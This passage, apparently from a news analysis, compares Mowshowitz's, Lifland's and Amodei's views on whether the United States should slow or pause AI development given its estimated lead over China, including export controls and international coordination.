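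Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Both support bills in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Chinese developers may also depend partly on American progress. To the extent that they advance by copying, as Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing, they have less to copy when American developers slow down. The same dependence makes stolen weights more valuable, so Anthropic's security work during its delay would help protect the lead that the delay puts at risk.

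Lifland thinks Amodei's approach is an unsatisfactory compromise. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably need China's cooperation. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. The risk is that a pause would use up the American lead during long talks and leave the United States with less to bargain with.

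Amodei's figures lend Lifland some support. In September he hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but in November he put the American lead at 6 to 12 months. The lead would cover that extra time only if export controls widened it or China slowed down as well. Amodei's plan included international coordination, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had earlier called for an international body that could slow AI development. Amodei also welcomed the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would not require either country to slow down.
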